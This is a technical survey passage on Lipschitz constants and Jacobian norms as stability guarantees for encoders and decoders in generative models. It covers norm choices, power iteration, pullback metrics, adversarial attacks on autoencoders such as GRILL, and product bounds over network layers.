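# Lipschitz and Jacobian Bounds on Neural Encoders and Decoders as Guarantees of Stability for Generative Models

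## What a sensitivity bound says about an encoder or decoder

A generative model is a neural network, or a group of them, that produces new images, text or other data resembling its training data. Most generative models use a network called the decoder to produce each output from a vector called a latent code. Many also have an encoder, a network that maps a data point to a latent code or to a probability distribution over latent codes. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, the latent code is sampled from that Gaussian, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the code. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the decoder is called the generator. It turns random codes into outputs, and its training signal comes from a second network that learns to distinguish those outputs from real data. A latent diffusion model starts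 from random noise in the latent space, removes the noise over many steps, and passes the resulting code to a decoder.

A small change in the input to an encoder or decoder can cause a large change in its output. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks in which a moderate perturbation of an input image makes a VAE reconstruct an image close to one the attacker chose. A sensitivity bound limits how large such jumps can be. It consists of a number and a proof that the output never moves further than that number times the distance the input moves.

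### The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

Let f be a network that takes k numbers and returns n numbers. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector. With L = 20, two latent codes 0.1 apart give outputs at most 2 apart.

The Jacobian J(x) describes the same sensitivity at a single point. It is the n × k matrix of partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For a very small step v, the output moves by about J(x)v. The Jacobian norm ‖J(x)‖ is the most that this matrix can stretch a vector of length one. When both lengths are Euclidean, it is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value. For example, a decoder with two latent coordinates and three output pixels might have a Jacobian with columns (3,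 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1) at some code. A step of 0.01 along the first coordinate then moves the output by about 0.05, the same step along the second moves it by about 0.01, and the spectral norm is 5.

On a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm found there (strictly the supremum, since no single point need attain it). For smooth f the proof adds up the local movements along the segment from x to y:

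f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

If M is the largest Jacobian norm in the region, the integrand's length is at most M‖y − x‖, so the left-hand side's length is too, and L ≤ M. Conversely, for a step from any point x in the direction that J(x) stretches most, the ratio of output movement to input movement approaches ‖J(x)‖ as the step shrinks, so L ≥ M. The integral is necessary because the mean value theorem, which guarantees a point where the derivative equals the average slope, fails for functions with several outputs. For example, a point that travels once around a circle without stopping has an average velocity of zero, but its velocity is never zero along the way.

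A bound on the derivative over a region may not bound the Lipschitz constant there if the region isn't convex. For example, suppose a function on the line equals 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 1.1, and stays there. If the region excludes the stretch from 1 to 1.1, the derivative is zero everywhere in the region. But the outputs at two points on either side of the gap differ by 1, and the points can be barely more than 0.1 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is 10. Certifying a decoder on several separate balls of latent codes therefore gives a guarantee for moves within each ball, but not for moves between balls.

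Most decoders are not smooth. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, and a network built from ReLUs has no Jacobian along the surfaces where some unit's input is zero. These surfaces have no volume, so *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) takes the supremum over the remaining points, relying on Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere. The line-integral argument also still holds. If a segment runs along a kink, almost any slight parallel shift of it meets the kinks only on a set of total length zero, so the inequality holds for the shifted segment and, by continuity, for the original. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) assigns each kink a generalized Jacobian, the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby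 smooth points, together with their weighted averages. The norm of an average cannot exceed the largest norm among the matrices averaged, so including the kinks leaves the maximum unchanged. The paper's theorem equates the Lipschitz constant with the largest generalized Jacobian norm on any open set, but the example with the gap shows that the set must also be convex.

Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, assigns relu a slope of 0 at zero, so it returns a slope of 2 for the whole expression there. They prove that such errors cannot arise in a ReLU network whose kink surfaces cross in the generic way, and that all but a measure-zero set of weight settings meet this condition. This result is less reassuring for networks whose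 weights have special structure, such as many weights set exactly to zero.

### No label to preserve

Much of the theory of Lipschitz bounds was developed for classifiers, whose stability is easy to define. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier robust at an input, for a given radius, if every input within that radius receives the same label. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and its margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2·L) can change the label. The margin alone does not guarantee robustness. For one small photograph, the paper plots an ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, beside a network with constant 1 that has a certified radius of about 0.24.

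This criterion does not carry over to a VAE. Barrett and colleagues point out that the reconstructions and the encoder's distribution are typically continuous, so any change to the input almost surely changes the reconstruction. Requiring unchanged output would therefore give a certified radius of zero at every image. A usable criterion instead requires the output to stay within a chosen distance r. Because a VAE also samples its latent code at random, Barrett and colleagues attach a probability to this requirement. This leads to their robustness margin, which the section on perturbed VAE inputs covers.

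Nothing inside a decoder determines how much its output can change before the change matters, so r has to be chosen separately. For a classifier, the margin sets this limit. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. A decoder's outputs are pixel values with a fixed meaning, and the same r can allow very different changes to an image. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A Euclidean tolerance of r = 2 permits every pixel to shift by about 0.07, which a viewer might hardly notice. It also permits four pixels to flip from black to white, which could close a gap in a digit, and the bound does not distinguish between the two changes.

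Stability also does not imply quality. A decoder that returns the same grey square for every code has Lipschitz constant 0. Brau and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, where a certificate around a wrong prediction guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same wrong prediction.

### What a complete bound states

The statement "the decoder is 20-Lipschitz" is incomplete. A usable version would specify the quantity being varied, the norms used for the input and output, the region where the bound holds, and the resulting change in output. For example, for any two latent codes within Euclidean distance 1 of a given code and at most 0.1 apart, the decoder's 784 pixel values differ by at most 2 in Euclidean norm.

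The bound must cover the encoder and decoder together if the input image is perturbed, but only the decoder if the latent code is perturbed. Sampling noise is a third case. The latent code of a VAE is z = μ(x) + σ(x)⊙ε, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the encoder's mean and standard deviation, ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Drawing fresh noise ε′ for the same image moves the code by σ(x)⊙(ε − ε′), whose root-mean-square length is √2·‖σ(x)‖. With ‖σ(x)‖ = 0.1 and a decoder constant of 20, the bound allows typical reconstructions of the same image to differ by about 2.8, so this argument cannot establish a tolerance of 2 even without a perturbation. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum length, guarantees that include it hold only with a stated probability.

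The region may be the whole input space, which gives the global constant, or a smaller set such as a ball around one latent code, which gives a local constant. The local constant is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, a ReLU has a global constant of 1 but a local constant of 0 on negative inputs. Attention layers, in which the input determines the weights that combine its parts, have a finite constant on every ball but no finite global constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects upper bounds on these local constants, which grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

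"Local" has two meanings in the literature. The definition above lets both points vary over the region, while *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one point at a nominal input and varies only the other. For a ReLU with nominal input −1 and a range from −3 to 1, the largest ratio of output change to input change is 1/2 with one point fixed, reached at 1, and 1 with both points free. The smaller number is enough to guarantee that outputs stay near the output at the nominal code, but it does not limit the distance between two perturbed outputs in the way the larger one does.

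The output range limits the step sizes for which a bound is useful. Two images in the 784-pixel example can differ by at most √784 = 28 in Euclidean distance. A decoder constant of 20 is therefore vacuous for latent steps of 1.4 or more, since 20 × 1.4 = 28.

### Changing the norm changes the number

Three norms dominate this literature. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. For a vector v with n coordinates,

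‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁,

‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞, ‖v‖₁ ≤ √n ‖v‖₂, and ‖v‖₁ ≤ n ‖v‖∞.

For 784 pixels, the factors are 28, 28 and 784. Converting a Lipschitz bound between norms takes one inequality on the input side and one on the output side. The table gives the converted bounds for a network with a Euclidean bound of L that maps 784 pixels to 784 pixels, such as a VAE that reconstructs its input from the encoder's mean.

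| Input norm | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 28 L | L | L |
| ℓ2 | 28 L | L | L |
| ℓ∞ | 784 L | 28 L | 28 L |

A perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 1/255, one grey level in an ordinary image file, has Euclidean length up to 28/255, or about 0.11. If the whole network has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 10, the reconstruction moves by at most 1.1.

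Converting a bound from one pair of norms to another can make it much looser. The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, has constant 1 from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞, but the table gives a bound of 28. From ℓ∞ to ℓ1, the identity's constant is exactly 784, because raising every pixel by the same amount raises the sum by 784 times that amount. Two papers that report constants of 1 and 784 may therefore be describing the same network, so constants from different papers can't be compared unless they use the same norms. It is usually better to compute the bound directly in the norms that the application needs.

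Barrett and colleagues use ℓ2 because earlier theory of VAE robustness did, and because squared Euclidean distance corresponds to the log probability of a Gaussian, a common model of a VAE's output. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) measures the decoder's input in ℓ∞ and its output in ℓ1. Since ℓ1 is the largest of the three norms and ℓ∞ the smallest, a bound K from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 holds for every combination in the table without a conversion factor. However, K may be far above the constant for a particular combination.

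The constant also depends on the units. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies a decoder's constant by 255, even though the decoder is unchanged.

### Upper bounds and lower estimates

The exact Lipschitz constant is rarely available. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no known method stays fast on all such networks as they grow. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for every network in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Their exact algorithm can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

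People compute either upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant or lower estimates of it. A certified upper bound is a number that the constant provably does not exceed. A lower estimate is an observed sensitivity, such as the ratio for one pair of codes or the true Jacobian norm at one point, and the constant must be at least that large. A claim of stability needs an upper bound to support it and a lower estimate to refute it. If a search over a million latent codes finds no Jacobian norm above 5, the constant may still be 500 because of a small region that the search missed. An upper bound of 500 is also compatible with a true constant of 5, so the gap between the two numbers reflects uncertainty about the network.

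Some published figures are neither upper nor lower bounds. Luo and colleagues describe a method called CLEVER, which samples gradient norms near an input and fits a statistical distribution to the largest of them to extrapolate the maximum. The extrapolated value can be above or below the true maximum. Similarly, a computed slope of 2 for the identity function looks like an observation but exceeds the function's true Lipschitz constant, which is 1.

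Mistaking an underestimate of the Lipschitz constant for an upper bound is the most damaging error, because the constant is the divisor in every guarantee. Brau and colleagues warn about the power method, a standard iteration for computing the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which approaches the norm from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small, and therefore a certified radius that is too large.

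### An encoder followed by a decoder

Suppose the encoder e has constant b and the decoder g has constant a. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(e(x)) − g(e(x′))‖ ≤ a ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

≤ ab ‖x − x′‖.

The first line uses the decoder's bound and the second uses the encoder's, so the Lipschitz constant of the composition is at most ab. Applying the same argument to the layers of one network gives the product bound, discussed in the section on bounding a network from its layers. In Barrett and colleagues' notation, b is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder's mean, so ab bounds the sensitivity of the reconstruction decoded from that mean. Drawing the code at random adds the noise term described earlier.

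The encoder and decoder bounds must use the same norm on the latent space. If the bounds are local, the decoder's bound must also cover the codes the encoder produces. For inputs within distance ρ of an image, an encoder with Lipschitz constant b produces codes within bρ of that image's code, so the decoder's bound must hold on a latent ball of radius at least bρ around that code.

The product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the constant of the two maps combined. Suppose the encoder multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the decoder multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each map has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged and have constant 1. The product is too large because it ignores direction, and here the decoder shrinks the coordinate that the encoder stretches most.

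The split between a and b also depends partly on the scale of the latent codes. If the encoder multiplies every code by ten and the decoder first divides by ten, the reconstructions stay the same, but b grows tenfold and a falls to a tenth. A decoder constant therefore means little unless we know how widely the latent codes are spread.

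## Measuring how sensitive a trained decoder is

Measuring a trained decoder's sensitivity is much easier than proving a bound on it, and a measurement can rule out a bound before anyone tries to prove it. The basic quantity is the spectral norm of the decoder's Jacobian J at one latent code. If the latent space has 20 coordinates, 20 derivative computations give the whole matrix, and a linear-algebra routine then computes its singular values, the largest of which is the spectral norm. Large image decoders need another method. SD-VAE, the autoencoder of the Stable Diffusion image generator, represents a 256 × 256 colour image with 4,096 latent numbers, so its decoder's Jacobian at each code has 196,608 rows, 4,096 columns and about 805 million entries.

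### The largest singular value at one code

Power iteration finds the largest singular value without forming the matrix. It needs two operations that automatic-differentiation software provides. A Jacobian-vector product takes a latent direction v and returns Jv, the rate at which the output moves as the code moves along v. A vector-Jacobian product takes a vector u with one entry per output and returns Jᵀu. Ordinary backpropagation computes this second product, which is the gradient, with respect to the code, of the sum of the outputs weighted by u. At a fixed code, the procedure is:

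1. Draw a random latent vector v and scale it to length one.
2. Compute u = Jv. The length of u is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu, and replace v with w/‖w‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which scales the component of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value. After rescaling, v points more closely along the most sensitive direction. The earlier example, with Jacobian columns (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), has singular values 5 and 1. If v starts with equal parts of both directions, the successive norm estimates are 3.606, 4.996 and 5.000. Luo and colleagues give an error that shrinks with the number of rounds like a power of σ₂/σ₁, the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If the two are nearly equal, v may converge slowly, but this has little effect on the norm estimate,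 because the decoder stretches any mixture of the two directions by nearly the same factor.

Each round requires one Jv product and one Jᵀu product. Each product takes a small multiple of the time needed to run the decoder once, regardless of the number of latent coordinates. Ten rounds on SD-VAE therefore require 20 products, while the full Jacobian requires 4,096. For software that offers only backpropagation, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points to a way to compute Jv. Because Jᵀu is linear in u, backpropagating a second time, through the computation of Jᵀu, gives Jv.

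Ten rounds is a common setting. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applies the method to one step of a recurrent network, with at most ten rounds and a relative tolerance of 0.001, and reports that 98.6% of the estimates across 1,100 test entries met the tolerance. An estimate can meet the tolerance and still be wrong, because if the starting vector has almost no component along the top direction, the estimate can stay near σ₂ for several rounds before it rises. Using several random starts makes this unlikely. The paper's method also required removing commands that block gradients inside the network, then checking that the network's outputs had not changed. A decoder with such commands needs the same removal and check, because the software differentiates a different function when gradients are blocked.

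A variant finds the least sensitive direction. *MIMFlow* (2026), a paper on image generation with invertible networks, repeatedly solves (JᵀJ + αI)w = v for a small positive α, again using only products with J and Jᵀ. This amplifies the components with small singular values and gives an estimate of the smallest singular value.

The alternation changes slightly for other norms. Jordan and Dimakis write the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 as the largest value of ‖J(z)ᵀu‖₁ over codes z in the region and vectors u with entries between −1 and 1. A single backward pass with any such u therefore gives a lower bound. To improve it, one can set v to the signs of Jᵀu, then u to the signs of Jv, and repeat. The bound never decreases, but it can stop short of the maximum.

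### Searching over codes

The Lipschitz constant of a decoder on a convex region depends on the most sensitive code in that region, so the search has to vary the code z as well as the direction v. After a few rounds of power iteration at z, the search holds v fixed and moves z along the gradient of ‖J(z)v‖ with respect to z, returning z to the region if the step takes it outside. It then updates v and repeats. Luo and colleagues use this kind of gradient-based search to check the known Lipschitz constants of activation functions numerically.

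Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm needs useful second derivatives, which many decoders lack. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small pieces of its input space, so its Jacobian is constant on each piece. The gradient of the Jacobian norm is therefore zero wherever it exists, and the search can't leave its starting point. A smooth last layer, such as a sigmoid that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, supplies some gradient but no information about which ReLUs would switch on further away. Maximising the ratio ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖/‖z − z′‖ over two codes a moderate distance apart works better. By the line-integral argument, the Jacobian norm somewhere on the segment between them is at least about as large as this ratio, so power iteration at points along the segment can raise the estimate.

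All of these procedures test only finitely many codes and directions, so they may miss the most sensitive ones. Their estimates are therefore lower bounds on the decoder's maximum sensitivity, barring rounding errors and software errors at kinks.

*diffGHOST* (2026), which generates synthetic trajectories with a diffusion model, runs power iteration at individual inputs, then uses Monte Carlo sampling to obtain a value that it treats as the model's global Lipschitz constant. This value may be far below the true constant, so a guarantee that divides by it may be false.

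### The pullback metric

Power iteration returns only one direction, but the pullback metric H(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z) describes the decoder's sensitivity in every direction. For a small latent step v, the output moves by a squared distance of about vᵀHv. H has one row and one column per latent coordinate. Its eigenvectors are the decoder's singular directions, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. In the example above, H is the diagonal matrix with entries 25 and 1.

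Random probes estimate H without the full Jacobian. Draw a vector u of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per output, and compute w = Jᵀu by backpropagation. The matrix wwᵀ then has the right average:

E[wwᵀ] = Jᵀ E[uuᵀ] J = JᵀJ = H,

because E[uuᵀ] is the identity matrix. Averaging wwᵀ over many probes and many latent codes gives an unbiased estimate of the average pullback metric. Jeong, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RB-LDC*, use 2,000 codes with four probes each, or 8,000 backward passes.

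The estimate is unbiased entry by entry, but its largest eigenvalue tends to be too high and its smallest too low. With a single probe at a single code, wwᵀ has one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖Jᵀu‖², whose average is the sum of all the squared singular values. More probes reduce the problem. Jeong and colleagues prove a sample-size result for the idealised case in which the vectors w are independent Gaussians with covariance H. With 8,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, every eigenvalue of the estimate is between about 0.71 and 1.35 times its true value, with probability of at least 97%. Unlike the output of power iteration, an eigenvalue from random probes can exceed the true value, so finding one above a claimed bound does not refute the bound. Computing ‖J(z)v‖ at an actual code, where v is the top eigenvector of the estimate, fixes this and takes only one more product.

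Averages over random directions also hide the worst case. For a random unit vector v in k dimensions, the mean of ‖Jv‖² is the sum of the squared singular values divided by k. A decoder with one singular value of 20 and 127 singular values of 1 therefore has a root-mean-square gain of only 2.03. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (Osipov, 2026) measured this sort of gain in autoencoders that compress simulations of a chemical transport equation, with a second network forecasting how the code changes over time. A penalty during training cut the gain from 3.38 to 1.02, but the error in the latent code rose from 1.16 to 4.22. Much of that rise may be a change of units, since spreading the codes out by a factor of 3.3 would lower the gain and raise the latent error by that factor. The decoded forecasts also became less accurate, however,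 so the smaller gain brought no benefit here.

### Sensitive directions in two image tokenizers

Jeong and colleagues measured the average pullback metric for SD-VAE and VA-VAE, two tokenizers, which are autoencoders that supply latent codes to diffusion models. They first whitened the codes to remove the effect of latent scale, using a linear map that makes the latent directions uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. They then grouped the codes into 2 × 2 blocks of neighbouring positions, with 16 numbers per block in SD-VAE and 128 in VA-VAE.

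The condition number of H, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, was 408.5 for VA-VAE and 19.8 for SD-VAE. Because eigenvalues of H are squared sensitivities, a small step in VA-VAE's most sensitive direction changes the image about 20 times as much as an equal step in its least sensitive direction. For SD-VAE, the ratio is about 4.4. A condition number stays the same if every sensitivity grows tenfold, so these figures do not rank the tokenizers by overall stability. They also depend on the block size. VA-VAE's condition number is 114.4 for single positions and 1,013.2 for 4 × 4 blocks.

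The researchers tested whether these directions matter for the errors that a trained diffusion model makes. They encoded 256 images, added noise to the codes, and had the model predict the clean codes in one step. Using the true codes, they then removed part of the prediction error along either the 16 most sensitive or the 16 least sensitive directions of each block. Both corrections removed the same amount of squared latent error, which was 2.72% of the total at the middle noise level. At that level, correcting the most sensitive directions cut the mean squared error of the decoded images by 18.96%, while correcting the least sensitive ones cut it by 0.33%. At the highest noise level, the first correction cut the image error by 34%, while the second slightly increased it. A linear decoder with the same H everywhere would never show such an increase, so the averaged metric is only an approximation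 for errors of this size.

RB-LDC, the method that gives the paper its name, uses the measured sensitivities to protect codes against noise. Before noise enters, an invertible linear layer multiplies direction i by √λᵢ, which raises its signal-to-noise ratio from ρ to ρλᵢ. The best linear estimate of the clean code then has error variance 1/(1 + ρλᵢ) in that direction, and the expected image error is roughly

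Σᵢ hᵢ/(1 + ρλᵢ),

where hᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of H. The method minimises this sum, accumulated over noise levels, while holding the total of the λᵢ fixed. With two directions of sensitivity h = 100 and h = 1, a total of 2 and ρ = 1, equal protection gives 50.5. Giving everything to the first direction gives 34.3, which is optimal but erases the second direction, so in practice every λᵢ must stay positive.

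The main evaluation uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely one set of images resembles another. It passes both sets through the Inception image classifier, computes the mean m and covariance C of the resulting features for each set, and combines them as

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

A lower FID is better, and identical means and covariances give zero. The perturbed FID compares 5,000 original images with reconstructions from their noisy codes. On VA-VAE with 2 × 2 blocks, RB-LDC lowered it by 17.1 points relative to equal protection, averaged over 15 noise levels and three runs. In one run, the average reduction was 15.4 points but the median was only 3.7, because the change varied widely between noise levels. The perturbed FID fell by 106 points at one moderate noise level and rose by 33 at a higher one. In a control, randomly assigning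 the same set of λᵢ to the directions raised the average perturbed FID by 2 points, which supports the claim that the directions matter.

Here, knowing the decoder's sensitive directions helped to repair noisy codes but did not give a better space in which to train a generator. After 400,000 updates, a diffusion model trained on the ordinary VA-VAE codes reached an FID of 3.87 for newly generated images, against 9.01 for the same architecture trained on RB-LDC codes. Whitening alone accounts for about half of the difference, since codes with whitening and equal protection gave 6.45. The theory covers how a linear estimator recovers a code from noise and leaves out the errors of a trained network. An alternative is to leave the codes unchanged and train the decoder on noisy latents, as discussed in the section on training a network whose constant is set in advance.

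Sensitive directions have other uses. *JIVE* (2026) looks for them in order to make generated samples more varied. It takes a generator that works in many steps, considers the map from an intermediate state to the predicted final image, and uses power iteration to find directions in which a small push changes the image most. One round is often a good enough approximation for this purpose, where any fairly sensitive direction will do, but it would be a poor basis for judging stability. (The sensitivity of a whole sampler to its starting noise comes up in the section on diffusion and flow models.)

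### When a weak attack makes a model look stable

An adversarial attack on an autoencoder measures its sensitivity. The attack searches for a small input perturbation that changes the reconstruction as much as possible. The size of that change divided by the size of the perturbation is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the encoder and decoder together. A failed search can therefore make a sensitive model look stable.

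Gradient-based searches can fail for reasons unrelated to stability. For example, the function tanh(100z) has slope 100 at z = 0, but at z = 1 its slope is so close to zero that a search starting there would hardly move. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, describe a related problem in attacks on deep autoencoders. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix, and matrices with singular values near zero can shrink it until the search stalls.

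Their attack, GRILL, changes the quantity that the search maximises. Let δ* be the change in the reconstruction and δₖ the change in the output of layer k. Earlier attacks maximise δ* or the change in the latent code. GRILL maximises δ* Σₖ δₖ, whose gradient is

(Σₖ δₖ) ∇δ* + δ* Σₖ ∇δₖ.

If ∇δ* nearly vanishes during backpropagation through the decoder, the second term still supplies a direction from the earlier layers. The factor δ* keeps the search aimed at damaging the final output. Maximising only the sum of the layer changes, without this factor, gave weaker attacks.

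The researchers tested five autoencoders, searching in each for a single perturbation that damages many images. On NVAE, a deep VAE with several levels of latent codes and many near-zero singular values, GRILL produced 38% to 57% more distortion than the older attacks at the same perturbation size. Estimates of NVAE's sensitivity based on the older attacks would therefore be at least 28% to 36% too low. On DiffAE, whose ill-conditioning is concentrated in one encoder layer, the gain was 14% to 16%. GRILL brought little or no gain on two models with milder conditioning, a β-VAE and a masked autoencoder, as expected if vanishing gradients limit the older attacks. However, it gained up to 13% on a third such model, so vanishing gradients probably explain only part of its advantage.

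The gap widened with a defence that adjusts the latent code before decoding. GRILL then exceeded the best older attack by up to 102% on NVAE and 78% on the β-VAE, where it had almost no advantage without the defence. Evidently, a defence can hinder the search for an attack more than it reduces sensitivity. GRILL's results are also lower estimates of sensitivity, and a single perturbation shared by all images will generally damage any one image less than one made for it.

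### How far lower estimates fall below upper bounds

If ‖J(z)v‖ = 35 at some code z for some unit vector v, then a claimed Lipschitz bound of 20 is false on any region around z. This does not show that a latent step of 0.1 can move the output by 3.5, because the decoder may be that steep only over a shorter distance. Refuting a claim about steps of a given size requires two codes that far apart whose outputs differ by more than the claim allows.

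If the measurement is below the claimed bound, the ratio of the two shows how loose the bound may be. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the largest Jacobian norm they found with the product bound on several classifiers. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the gap for networks on MNIST digits and estimates the lower value from pairs of test images.

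| Network | Source | Lower estimate | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with two inputs | Khromov and Singh | 144.2 | 389.1 | 2.7 |
| Fully connected MNIST encoder | *Lipschitz Bound Analysis* | 18.91 | 800.5 (tighter method), 2,041.6 (simple method) | 42, 108 |
| Convolutional MNIST network | *Lipschitz Bound Analysis* | 2.25 | 733.2 | 326 |
| ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier | Khromov and Singh | – | – | about 10⁴⁰ |

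The MNIST ratios probably exaggerate the looseness of the upper bounds. Two different digits are far apart, so the ratio for a pair averages the slope over a long segment and misses short steep stretches. Khromov and Singh found that pairs of points gave worse estimates than Jacobian norms. For ResNet50, the gap is a factor of 10⁴⁰, which a weak search can't plausibly explain, so the product bound is useless there.

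Some published "lower bounds" on a network's Lipschitz constant can exceed it. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the spectral norm of the product of a network's weight matrices as a lower bound, which can fail for ReLU networks. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. The product would be the network's slope if both ReLUs were active at once, but no input activates both.

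Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant, at least near the data, is much closer to the lower estimate than to the product bound. Their best evidence is the classifier with two inputs, where a million points densely cover the whole input square. The largest Jacobian norm among those points was 144.2, compared with 135.8 among the training points alone. Such coverage is impossible for images, so for the classifier ResNet18 they mixed the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at a million mixtures were higher than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.

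They explain the agreement by noting that a classifier changes fastest near the boundaries between classes and training points lie close to those boundaries. A decoder has no classes, and it may well change fastest in the gaps between clusters of codes, where one kind of image has to turn into another and few encoded training images fall. A search on a decoder should therefore include codes on the segments between encoded images, and codes drawn from the distribution the decoder will receive in use.

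## Bounding a network from its layers

A search over latent codes can only raise the lower estimate. An upper bound that covers every code can come from the weights alone. Suppose a network is a chain of K layers and layer i has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Repeating the earlier argument for an encoder followed by a decoder, one layer at a time, gives

Lip(f) ≤ L₁ L₂ ⋯ L_K.

This is the product bound. Norms in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

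### Constants of the individual layers

A dense layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly the spectral norm of W.

A convolution is also linear, and its constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix that acts on the whole image. This can exceed the norm of the small kernel. Brau and colleagues describe how to find the constant for a circular convolution, where the image wraps around at its edges. A Fourier transform, which preserves length, splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, with a row and a column for each channel. The layer's constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For example, the one-channel kernel (−1, 2, −1) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 2 − 2cos ω. This factor reaches 4 for a signal that alternates in sign, while the kernel's Euclidean norm is √6, about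 2.45.

Most decoders pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them, and the circular formula can then underestimate the norm. On a line of three positions, it gives 3 for this kernel, but the zero-padded convolution has norm 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Applying the formula to a grid enlarged by the kernel's width gives a valid bound, because the larger circular convolution contains the zero-padded one as a submatrix. Here that bound is 4, which is slightly loose. Upsampling layers can also increase the network's bound. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each value in a 2 × 2 block doubles its Euclidean norm, so three such steps, from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256, contribute a factor of 8.

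The Lipschitz constant of an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately is its steepest slope. This is 1 for ReLU and tanh, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. A sigmoid with output s has slope s(1 − s), which is at most 1/4. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities p, has Jacobian diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the norm of this matrix is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. Since p₂ ≤ 1 − p₁, the norm is at most 2p₁(1 − p₁), which is at most 1/2. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave 1 for both sigmoid and softmax. Bounds that use those values are valid, but each sigmoid layer makes them four times larger than necessary.

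A residual block adds its input to the output of an inner network φ, giving x + φ(x). If φ has Lipschitz constant L, the block's constant is at most 1 + L by the triangle inequality. Twenty blocks with L = 1 therefore have a product bound of 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound is exact only if φ can change the output in the same direction as the skip connection. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

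Luo and colleagues bound a network with arbitrary branches by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and summing the products. Multiplying block by block, which they describe as a tighter alternative, gives the same bound for a chain of residual blocks, because expanding the product of the factors 1 + Lᵢ gives exactly one term per path.

### When power iteration breaks the proof

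Software often estimates a layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below because ‖Wv‖ can't exceed it for any unit vector v. The product of these estimates is therefore not a proven upper bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) acknowledge this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, but note that five iterations were accurate enough in earlier work on invertible networks.

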